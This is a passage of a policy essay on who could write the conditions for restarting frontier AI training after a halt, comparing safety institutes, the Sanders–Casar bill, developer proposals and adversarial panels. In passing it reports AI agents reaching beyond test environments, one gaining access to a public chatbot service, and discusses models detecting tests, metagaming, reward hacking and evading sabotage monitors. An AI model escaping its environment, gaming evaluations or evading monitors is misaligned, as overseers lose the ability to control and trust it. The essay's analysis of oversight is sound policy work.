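A monitor has to be tested on many attempts to show that it rarely misses. One that caught 99 attempts out of 100 could still have a true miss rate of more than 4%, even though its developer could claim to have met the standard. If the true miss rate were 1%, the chance of catching *n* independent attempts in a row would be 0.99 to the power *n*, which first drops below 5% when *n* is 299. The monitor would therefore have to catch all 299 attempts to give 95% confidence that it misses fewer than one in a hundred. If it missed one, the test would need 473 attempts. If the 299 were the 30% held back for the final run, the evaluator would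 have to write about 1,000 in all. Showing a miss rate below one in a thousand with the same confidence would take 2,995 attempts without a miss.

An institute would know to put such numbers into the item. But the calculation assumes that the attempts in the test resemble those in real use, and a model that detects the test may behave differently. The members acknowledge this and warn that a model may detect a test without writing anything about it, and that measuring this unwritten awareness is still an open line of research. Running more attempts would not help, because all of them could share the same flaw.

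The guidance also leaves out most of the tests that a restart checklist would need. It excludes propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way; agentic evaluations, which measure how it performs when using tools and working through long tasks; and attempts to break a model's safeguards. A sabotage test would usually involve both propensity and agentic evaluation. The members note that much of their advice also applies to agents, which they plan to cover next. But ten governments took about 20 months from the network's launch to agree on the easiest part of the subject.

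They also warn that automation leads evaluators to favour what a machine can score over what they want to know. An institute drafting a checklist would face the same temptation, and could end up with a dozen well-specified items on measurable behaviour and a vague one on whether the model's goals are what its developers intended.

### Open questions and joint tests

In February, the members listed open questions, including whether evaluators should begin with a risk model, an account of how what they are measuring could lead to real harm. They disagreed about how flexible report templates should be and had not settled what to publish, what to test first when money and staff are short, or how to test a whole AI system, including the software and tools around the model.

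Three institutes have since each published a paper on a single question. Singapore's explains how to test whole systems in realistic environments, measuring both the result and how the system reached it. Canada's covers disclosure. The French institute recommends first asking what decision a test will inform, for whom, and which results would change the next step. According to UK AISI, it also advises starting with quick tests and going deeper where they turn something up. The French advice is the most useful for a restart, because whoever adopted it would have to say in advance which results would keep the halt in place. None of the three papers covers risk models, but without one a drafter cannot connect a score on a sabotage test to any particular chance of disaster.

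The members have also tested models together. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes an exercise on whether models that seem safe in English are also safe in other languages. Singapore, Japan and the UK led it, and Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea took part. The United States was the only member missing. The exercise was partly meant to improve the testing method, and the members' later points of agreement include a warning that safeguards may work differently across languages and cultures. Someone drafting the checklist who works only in English might not think to require tests in languages such as Korean or Swahili.

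That is a benefit of having ten institutes. But agreeing on how to test safeguards in several languages does not halt any country's AI industry. The members have yet to show that they could agree on a test that might stop an American company from training.

### China, and American interests

China is not a member of the network, so Beijing would have reason to see the members' checklist as the work of the United States and its partners. CAISI, the American institute, has given Beijing more reason to do so. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) states that CAISI will "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network, and that its participation is meant to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence." The text also shows American influence, since the members built their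 guidance chiefly on a NIST document and refer readers to it throughout for details.

One reply is that China can use a test without joining the body that wrote it. The guidance is public, so a Chinese laboratory could already follow it. This works less well for tests with secret questions. Secrecy helps make an institute a good author at home, but it makes the institute less acceptable abroad, because Chinese officials could not check that the American questions were fair and American officials would not hand them over. The two countries could instead agree on a public specification, each write their own questions to it, and run both sets on the same model to see whether the results match. The language exercise was a small step towards such a comparison, though among friendly governments.

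Unlike the UN panel, the network also has the American government's participation. In September Trump told the UN General Assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Yet his administration has stayed in the network and takes credit for founding it. If a halt began as an agreement between the United States and China, CAISI could draft for the American side and negotiate with a Chinese counterpart. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, has called for an agreement between the two countries on "basic inspections and safety standards."

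A government's priorities can also change while the halt is in force. At the 2024 launch, the members wanted a new phase of international cooperation on AI safety. Their 2026 guidance is meant to build trust and support "confident adoption" of AI. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CAISI to work on the security of AI systems and help industry develop voluntary standards. CAISI would need new instructions before it could write binding conditions for a restart, and a later administration could withdraw those instructions.

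Supporters of the institutes could answer that if voters choose a government that wants faster AI development, accountability means its institute should reflect that choice. The answer is fair for most public policy but awkward for a checklist, because developers may need years to meet an item and a new government could delete it before they did. There is some evidence that technical work survives a change of emphasis, although it comes from warnings that placed no burden on any company. These warnings, about models that cheat or recognise tests, appear in guidance that the members finished after they had dropped "safety" from the name, with the Trump administration taking part.

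### How to measure and how much is enough

Even if every member stayed committed, agreeing on test methods would not give the network a shared standard. In 2024, members planned to work on shared ways of interpreting tests, but their first guidance understandably leaves interpretation out. Two institutes can run the same test, get the same 97% result, and disagree about whether a company should be allowed to continue, because one government is more worried about sabotage and the other about falling behind.

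An institute has an advantage over an international panel because it is part of a government that can legally choose the standard. Its staff could tell a minister that a given test can show a miss rate below 1% but not below 0.1%, and the minister could decide whether 1% is acceptable and defend that choice in parliament.

Ten ministers doing this separately would be a problem. If Japan accepted 97% and France insisted on 99.9%, a company that could move its training would have a reason to go to Japan. Governments could prevent this by negotiating a common minimum, though they would then bargain over numbers much as IPCC delegates bargain over sentences. The institutes could at least explain to the negotiators what each number meant.

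### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The United States could also write a checklist alone. The bill that Sanders and Casar introduced on 23 September 2026 would do this through a new cabinet-level agency. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposes pausing advanced AI development until the agency is running and has established "clear rules and model review processes." An Artificial Intelligence Advisory Board of experts would give the agency independent scientific and technical advice. According to Roll Call, the rules would require companies to submit plans before development and obtain approval before public release.

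The agency would therefore be the author. Sanders gave a slightly different impression at the launch, promising safety rules "developed by the most knowledgeable scientists in our country," as quoted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. In their summary, the sponsors give the scientists only an advisory role and do not specify who would appoint the board, whether the agency would have to publish the board's advice, or what would happen if the agency ignored it.

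More importantly, the pause would end once the rules exist, whether or not anyone has solved an alignment problem. Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026) describes it as lasting until the department is fully staffed and has written its safety rules. Those rules would set the actual conditions for restarting training, and the summary contains no minimum standard for them. A president who wanted training to resume could appoint a secretary who wrote short, easy rules. A president who opposed AI regulation could leave the department unstaffed, but the pause would then continue, which would create strong pressure to staff it quickly with people who would let companies proceed.

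Congress would write some of the checklist itself. Casar highlighted a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the capacity to help design weapons of mass destruction, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. This list identifies problems without specifying the evidence required or the standard to meet. The outcome could depend entirely on how "capacity" is interpreted. Many capable models can deceive someone if a tester asks them to, so a strict reading might leave almost nothing that a company could train. An agency that counted only deception against a developer's instructions would allow many more systems, and would need the propensity tests that the network has not yet covered.

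The sponsors' descriptions of the permanent ban also vary. In the one-page summary, superintelligence includes systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains. In the press release, it means a system that exceeds human performance across most domains. A model that only equalled human performance would be banned under the first definition but not the second, and no checklist could lift the ban. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, released by Sen. Bernie Sanders' office on 3 September, listed the ability to subvert shutdown commands among the grounds for a ban. Under the later summary, the agency would supervise the removal of that ability. This difference affects what the rules would have to contain, because a developer can plan for a defect that it is allowed to fix.

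The bill would give regulators full access to companies' systems, staff and facilities, and would require companies building advanced AI to have a federal charter. For now, it faces long odds in the Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. The new Democratic majorities may be more supportive, but Trump would still be president.

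### Amodei's outline

Amodei published a less drastic design on 30 November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it and the societies that govern it. The essay proposes five principles for legislation, which Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) set out in detail:

- Developers would have to assess risks when they start training a new frontier model and when they begin using it internally, as well as at release.
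- A government body or accredited third parties would test and audit models, and authorities could block those posing unacceptable risks.
- Independent evaluators would get access close to that of employees.
- Developers would wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successor, and the responsible agency could extend the wait.
- Authorities could block the training or deployment of a model that reached a given level of capability without meeting the safety and security standards for that level.

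The last principle comes closest to a restart checklist, applied to one model at a time. Government would enforce the standards, but the outline leaves open who would write them. It could be the agency that blocks models, a body like CAISI, the accredited testers, or Congress. Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, so California or New York might write stricter standards of their own.

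Anthropic had published a more detailed framework in June. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that it would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (a measure of total training computation) and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Officials would review those criteria at least annually. Third parties would test for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. Amodei compares the scheme to the Federal Aviation Administration's aircraft inspections, but those inspectors have an established standard to apply, and somebody would first have to write one for loss of control.

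Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, supports much of the outline but asks who would audit the risk assessments, decide what they must contain, and judge whether they are good enough. Mowshowitz also doubts that anyone can specify a report that a determined company could not game, and points out that Anthropic already wrote one safety framework to comply with California law alongside its own policy. A government author would have to expect companies to do the same, preparing one set of documents for the checklist and working from another.

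Under the Sanders–Casar bill, nobody could resume advanced development until the agency had finished writing the checklist, so each month of delay would extend the halt. Amodei proposes no general halt. If an agency had not yet written a standard for some level of capability, it could hardly block a model for failing to meet it, although it might still use its general power to stop models that posed unacceptable risks. Developers would therefore lose from delay under the bill and gain from it under Amodei's plan, so they would presumably lobby for faster writing under the first and slower writing under the second.

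Charlie Bullock, senior policy director at the research organisation LawAI, doubts that Anthropic would support a strong version of the plan proposed by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. According to Common Dreams, Bullock said the only federal bill the company's lobbyists had backed was an industry draft from October, which would have let the government block dangerous models only when they threatened imminent catastrophic harm. He suggested writing the bill Amodei describes and letting Anthropic say publicly whether it supports it.

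## The case for the developers themselves

The leading developers could write a restart checklist among themselves without waiting for a law. Unlike any panel or institute, they have the models and years of unpublished results, and they employ most of the people who have tried to align a frontier system.

The results would be the hardest part to replace. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes how the company looks for signs of misalignment throughout reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for doing tasks well. The company also compares models' behaviour in tests with their behaviour in real use. Models that often engaged in "metagaming", roughly, reasoning about the test itself, heeded warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. This surprised the researchers, since one would expect a model to behave better when it knows it is being tested.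 A drafter without access to records of real use could not have discovered this.

Outsiders have also been wrong about more basic facts. In December Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 floating-point operations each. That was far below outside estimates, according to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026). A treaty banning training runs above 10^26 operations would have allowed most of those models, including some that advanced the frontier.

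If a law required companies to hand over such information, somebody else could write the checklist. But outside drafters can demand a result only if they know it might exist, and few would have thought to ask about metagaming. This is a good reason to include developers in the drafting, though a weaker one for giving them control of the text.

Developers have already done some of the drafting. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), a team at OpenAI, released test data and code for scoring how well a monitor can read a model's chain of thought. Their metric, g-mean², multiplies the share of bad runs that a monitor catches by the share of honest runs that it leaves alone. A monitor that catches every sabotage attempt but flags 2% of honest runs scores 0.98, and so does one that misses 2% of attempts but never raises a false alarm. The first is better for a restart decision, because a missed sabotage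 attempt could do far more harm than a false alarm. A drafter could borrow the metric but would need to add a separate minimum for the share of attempts caught.

Companies can also agree quickly. In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower improvement of AI models so that work on the risks could keep up. Six companies signed a common text on safety by the end of that month. The safety institutes took about 20 months to finish their first guidance, although that guidance is technical and the companies' text is only about a page long.

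### OpenAI's proposal

On 22 November, Jakub Pachocki proposed in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would promise not to cross until "our ability to understand and monitor AI behavior achieves a certain concrete milestone".

Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text it has not seen. Lower perplexity is better. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4, and one that always gave it a probability of one in two would have a perplexity of 2.

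OpenAI reports the logarithm of this number, called the loss. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A recent model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics scored about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the perplexities are roughly 2.7, 2.5 and 2.1. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be. He thinks AI could produce a rush of advances in training methods as soon as 2027. Perplexity is attractive because it may stay informative while ordinary benchmarks go out of date, and because it works the same way whether people or AI systems do the research.

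Pachocki listed several weaknesses of perplexity as a measure. Companies use different data, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity does not correspond to any task that people care about. It also misses improvements made after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Nobody knows the lowest achievable loss. Near that floor, small improvements in perplexity would mean larger leaps in capability, so a limit there would have to be very precise. OpenAI's figures come from internal code that outsiders cannot use to verify them, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

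Sam Altman and Greg Brockman took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold, with monitorability as the focus of the first. They also wanted standards that would "accommodate different technical approaches". Pachocki's example of a milestone, a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, is somewhat at odds with that aim, because a developer might find another way to make its models easy to monitor. A milestone based on a test score or an expert judgement would allow for other methods.

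### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. He agreed that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement (AI systems developing ever more capable successors) without human oversight, but he thinks loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

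Reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss. Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single measure of a model's general capability. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the figures.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
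| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Anthropic's models show the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. thezvi had already noticed in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's curve hardly moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart.

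Kaplan also expected companies to game a loss limit. Some might rely more heavily on reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores instead of doing what its developers want. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's automated misalignment score fell as its pretrained models grew, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. If that trend is real, a cap on pretraining could result in less aligned models. Kaplan cautioned that the trend is harder to interpret because the larger models are more aware of being tested.

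Kaplan wants to combine several measures instead of setting a single limit: capability scores taken after all training, direct tests of whether a model can evade its monitors, and tracking of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Kaplan also supports Amodei's ideas of embedding outside auditors and requiring a waiting period before a new model helps build its successor.

This exchange is evidence in the developers' favour, because within two weeks a rival had used unpublished data to find a serious fault in a proposed yardstick. But the argument was mostly about where development should stop. The two companies have offered much less on what must happen after that, which is what a restart checklist covers.

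| | Pachocki | Altman and Brockman | Kaplan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where development stops | A limit based partly on perplexity, with no figure | Successive thresholds, with no figures | A mix of measures instead of loss alone |
| Problem | Understanding and monitoring AI behaviour | Monitorability, at the first threshold | Evasion of monitors and self-improvement without oversight |
| Evidence | One example, a successor to chain-of-thought monitors | A demonstration of safeguards | Tests of evasion, data on research speed, embedded auditors |
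| Standard | Blank | "Sufficient" | None reported |
| Author | Blank | Blank | None reported |

The companies may not agree on the problem when they try to define it for the checklist. Kaplan shares Pachocki's concern about unwritten reasoning, and reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning when asked. But Kaplan thinks developers can still catch specific misconduct, such as tampering with a test, if they strengthen the monitoring models along with the models being monitored. On that view, a successor to chain-of-thought monitors might be useful but unnecessary. OpenAI could write a checklist item that requires a successor, while Anthropic could write one that improved versions of today's monitors would satisfy.

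Neither company has proposed a way to settle such a dispute. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), Reuters pointed out that Pachocki had not specified the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. In an earlier essay, from September, Pachocki wanted commitments such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy to evolve into "widely mandated safety bars", which auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce. This suggests that the companies' own policies would serve as the first draft of the checklist, even if outsiders enforced it.

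### The White House accord and the Frontier Model Forum

Altman has linked the perplexity proposal to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which the companies promised to set safety standards together. President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the accord on 29 September, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026).

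The accord sets out four layers of control. A company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure any problems are fixed. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices.

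Those meetings are the obvious place for developers to write a checklist. So far, though, the accord sets out how to check controls but not how good they must be. It does not appoint a common auditor or choose a testing method, as Business Standard noted, so one company's auditor could approve something that another's would reject. It also has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) described it as formalising industry self-regulation and reported that Amodei, who signed for Anthropic, called it only "a start".

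The companies also have an organisation that could do the work between meetings. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The Forum publishes technical guidance on safety practices and helps members share information about threats and vulnerabilities. Its staff could circulate drafts, collect objections and update the text, which would be difficult for executives who meet a few times a year. But the Forum belongs to its members and depends on their money. Neither xAI nor Nvidia was among those first six, so a Forum draft would need a way to include the accord's other signatories.

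### Antitrust law

US antitrust law prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement among the biggest AI companies to stop training above some level would limit what they can later sell. A safety motive might not protect them. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' society had banned its members from competitive bidding and argued that low bids would lead to dangerous structures. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because it amounted to a claim that competition itself was harmful.

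The legal risk depends on what the companies agree on. Competitors often write technical standards together, and courts are more tolerant of this when the process is fair and the standard has a sound technical basis. A shared method for measuring monitorability should be fairly safe. A private promise not to train until everybody meets the standard would be riskier, as would a test that only the largest companies could afford.

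Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before working on safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. Amodei suggested that the government give the leading companies waivers. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, replied that a "small group of commercially aligned companies" must not write the rules under the protection of such a waiver. Gomez has a commercial interest as well, because Cohere might have to follow rules written by larger rivals. His objection still matters because a waiver would remove one of the few legal protections smaller companies have against a checklist designed to keep them out.

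Developers might not need a waiver if a government imposed the halt. American law generally protects companies that jointly ask the government for a rule, even one that would reduce competition. Developers could draft a checklist together and submit it to Congress or an agency, which could change it before making it binding. Their legal position is therefore strongest when someone else decides the final text.

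### Two pauses in 2026

As far as outsiders can tell, OpenAI and Anthropic each set their own conditions for ending this year's pauses.

In September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. Altman and Brockman mentioned the pause in one sentence of their November post, writing that the company had used it for safety and security work "at a real competitive cost". InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, linked the pause to a series of security incidents, including one in which an AI agent gained access to a public chatbot service during a training task. The post does not list the conditions for restarting or explain who set them. Early that month, Fortune (2026) had quoted OpenAI's assurance that people still "decide whether to scale, pause, or deploy systems". Those people work for OpenAI, so the company presumably wrote the conditions and judged whether it had met them, and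 outsiders had no published list to check that judgment against.

Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that the company had decided to require "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

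According to Mynavi News, Anthropic also said that during the delay it had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, with more than 100 others to follow, and had begun requiring tightly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. It was also revising its reinforcement learning tasks and pretraining data to improve alignment. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) adds that the company had fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Smaller research runs continued, and Amodei said the delay would last longer if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

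All of this describes work done, but a checklist would have to state the result the work must achieve. For instance, it could require that a skilled team of attackers fail to steal the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) within a set number of weeks. Anthropic has named two problems, security and alignment, but has not published its standard for either. It could lower that standard in January without anyone outside the company noticing, and AI companies have loosened even their published safety policies before.

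Outsiders could not easily confirm the dates either. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter essay, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November schedule or will see the day pretraining begins. The essay does give one reason to believe there was a delay. Anthropic had already told investors in its October share prospectus that it had delayed a pretraining run for more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. According to the essay, the prospectus said the delay was needed to protect the weights from theft. Amodei later gave alignment as a further reason. The two accounts are compatible, but a list published at the start would have shown whether alignment was always a condition.

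Anthropic's promise to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" could help, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators with badges and company laptops could see when a training run began, but they could judge whether it should have begun only if the company told them what it was trying to achieve. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution told the Associated Press that such auditing would remain "company-controlled" until the companies had settled their commitments and made them public.

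Critics also doubt that a standard a company can reach in six weeks is demanding enough. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that getting the risk very low would take many years of slower development. Anthropic was preparing for its next model and Lifland was thinking about superintelligence, so their standards were for different things. But a restart checklist might have to cover both, and a developer writing it would be under pressure to choose the standard it could meet by January.

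### Coordinated pausing

Researchers had already designed a way for companies to stop and restart together. Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed a scheme with five steps:

1. Developers or outside bodies test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as developing new biological weapons or finding security flaws in software.
2. When a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it. The developer also pauses work on similar models, restricts access to any that are already in use, and publishes no related research.
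3. The developer or a third party tells the other developers, who pause work on similar models of their own.
4. The developer isolates the model, studies why it failed and tries to make it safer.
5. Developers resume only after reaching certain safety thresholds.

Alaga and Schuett's pausing scheme could take four forms. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, or agree in advance on when to pause. They could all hire the same auditor and pause if any model failed the auditor's tests, or a law could require them to pause. Developers, an outside evaluator or a university centre could write the tests, and someone else could run them. Alaga and Schuett suggested the Frontier Model Forum as one possible go-between for warnings and noted that using a third party might reduce the antitrust problem.

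Under this scheme, much of the restart checklist would come from the failed test. If a model had helped to design a weapon, the first item would be to show that it no longer could. After a general halt, there would be no failed test to start from, so whoever wrote the checklist would have to choose the problems as well as the tests. However, Alaga and Schuett did not set the scheme's threshold for failing a model, which they called one of its most important and most difficult parts. If the threshold were too low, companies would keep stopping for no good reason, and if it were too high, a dangerous model would pass.

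OpenAI's pause in September resembled the second step of coordinated pausing without the third. Altman and Brockman complained in November that they were making important safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". Under coordinated pausing, the other companies would have received a warning if a failed test had caused the pause, and each would have known what the others had promised to do. The 2023 paper also cites a survey in which experts showed little support for AI companies scrutinising one another's work. Kaplan's reply to Pachocki suggests that such scrutiny can be useful, at least when it happens in public.

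### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

The American nuclear industry has written and applied its own safety standards for more than four decades. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission urged the industry to set its own standards of excellence. By the end of the year the utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every company that ran a nuclear power plant joined.

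INPO writes detailed objectives for running a plant well, which go beyond what the law requires. Its teams, which include staff on loan from other utilities, inspect and grade each plant about every two years. INPO keeps the grades from the public, but chief executives have heard one another's grades at an annual meeting, and the industry's mutual insurer considers them when it sets premiums. The owner of a badly run plant therefore pays more for insurance, and its chief executive loses standing among peers.

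In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees explained why the utilities accepted this. After Three Mile Island, executives believed that a serious accident at any plant could end the whole industry, so each utility had a reason to care how the others ran their reactors. They knew that a federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, backed INPO. At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, years of criticism from INPO had little effect. The regulator shut the plant in 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then pressed the owner's board for changes, and senior executives left.

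AI companies share some of the utilities' fear. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments before the White House brought the companies together, and another such incident could bring stricter rules for all of them. But customers who lose trust in one AI company can switch to another, so a company may also gain from a rival's accident. Utilities mostly sold electricity in separate territories at prices set by public authorities, so they could share safety lessons without losing customers to each other. Amodei says that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and Pachocki acknowledges in his post that even publishing a loss curve gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position.

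AI also has no federal counterpart to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. If a company ignored a standard written under the White House accord, the others could complain, but no regulator could step in as the commission did at Peach Bottom. Congress could create such a regulator, and giving it the power to block training would make an industry checklist far more credible.

Developers would still have to write some of their standards without a working example, because nobody has yet built an AI system far beyond human ability and kept it under control. The people who wrote INPO's standards knew what a well-run plant looked like. They could draw on decades of experience with reactors, including the US Navy's, and INPO's first president had commanded the first nuclear submarine.

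Even with those advantages, INPO did not decide when a reactor could restart after the accident. Three Mile Island's other reactor was undamaged, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered it to stay shut, set the conditions for restarting it and held hearings on whether its owner had met them. The reactor restarted in 1985.

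## The case for a panel built from people who disagree

Opponents of the Three Mile Island plant took part in the hearings on its restart and could question the owner's evidence. A panel built from people who disagree would bring opponents in earlier, while the conditions were still being drafted. Its members would include people who think advanced AI could kill everyone, people who find that fear overblown, and people who expect alignment to take decades, all working on the same text.

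A checklist written by people who disagree would be harder to dismiss. When about 400 scientists asked for binding containment standards in October, opponents could point out that Yann LeCun had not signed. If LeCun had helped to write a restart checklist, a company that called an item alarmist would have to explain why a famous sceptic of AI risk had accepted it. A campaigner who called the same item too favourable to industry would have to explain why panel members worried about AI risk had accepted it too.

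Opponents also find weak items that allies miss. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic showed in less than two weeks that a limit based on OpenAI's preferred measure could have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Scientists who have worked with their rivals report similar experiences. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, surveyed or interviewed 29 researchers from 13 such projects. One said their team discovered that its own choice of analysis had partly caused the contradiction with the other side's model. The neutral arbiters who ran some of the projects could see that the teams, working alone, would have made different choices and reached confident, contradictory results.

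### Two kinds of sceptic

The word "sceptic" covers two groups that would want opposite changes to a checklist. Catastrophe sceptics doubt that AI could cause a disaster large enough to justify a halt, and they would shorten the list. Alignment sceptics, who doubt that anyone will soon learn to make very capable AI safe, would lengthen it or refuse to sign one.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, take a moderately sceptical view of AI catastrophe in "AI as Normal Technology", a 2025 essay in their newsletter AI Snake Oil. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades, as fast as people and organisations could adapt. They think people can keep control of AI without technical breakthroughs or drastic policies. If they are right, drastic measures designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much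 worse. A halt is among the most drastic AI policies, so they would presumably want every checklist item to justify the delay it caused.

They might not make the evidence easier to produce. One of their examples is a sepsis detection tool from the medical software company Epic. The tool looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. A drafter with that case in mind would be reluctant to accept results that a developer had obtained only on its own test set.

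The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that has proposed an international agreement to halt advanced AI development, represents scepticism about alignment. MIRI thinks that alignment is probably a difficult technical problem and that it is hard to be confident in any solution. A five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short, so MIRI wants governments to prepare for a much longer one. It also thinks world leaders would need time to deal with concentrated power, misuse and mass unemployment, even if alignment turned out to be easy. A MIRI drafter might therefore add items unrelated to alignment, or might refuse to sign, arguing that a list of achievable items implies that somebody knows how much alignment progress is enough to resume training.

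Take the item requiring monitors to catch at least 99% of a model's attempts at sabotage, with false alarms in at most 1% of honest runs. The two groups might rewrite it like this:

- Catastrophe sceptic: "Before letting a model control a critical system, the operator shows, in that setting, that staff can monitor the model, override it and switch it off."
- Alignment sceptic: "Monitors catch at least 99.9% of sabotage attempts by a model that is more capable than they are and knows how they work, and researchers can explain why the result will hold for the next model."

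Each version exposes a fault in the original. A laboratory score may poorly predict what happens in a hospital or a power station, and a monitor can pass because the model it watches is clumsy. A drafter could fix both faults by testing a strong, well-informed model in a realistic setting. People would still disagree about whether the item should block training or only certain uses, and whether anyone has to explain why a good result will carry over to a more capable system.

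Catastrophe sceptics might also vote to delete the original item because they think it unnecessary, and alignment sceptics because they think it worthless. Together they could remove it even though they want opposite things in its place.

### Adversarial collaboration

Psychologists have a method called adversarial collaboration for getting opponents to work together. *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, by Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, describes it as opposing scientists jointly designing decisive tests. The psychologist and Nobel laureate Daniel Kahneman promoted the idea after years of unproductive exchanges with critics.

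One of those critics was Ralph Hertwig. Kahneman had found that people often judge a woman called Linda more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Hertwig argued that the error came largely from how researchers had worded the question. In 2001 the two published joint experiments on the wording, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter, along with a protocol for others to follow. Its main steps would also suit a checklist panel:

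1. Agree on the question. Opponents often discover that they have been using one word for two things. On a restart panel, some members might take "monitoring" to mean reading a model's reasoning, while others meant predicting what it will do.
2. Agree on the test. Each side states in advance which results would change its mind, at least somewhat, and how it would interpret results it did not expect.
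3. Appoint an arbiter whom both sides trust. The arbiter records the predictions, settles disputes about design and keeps the data.
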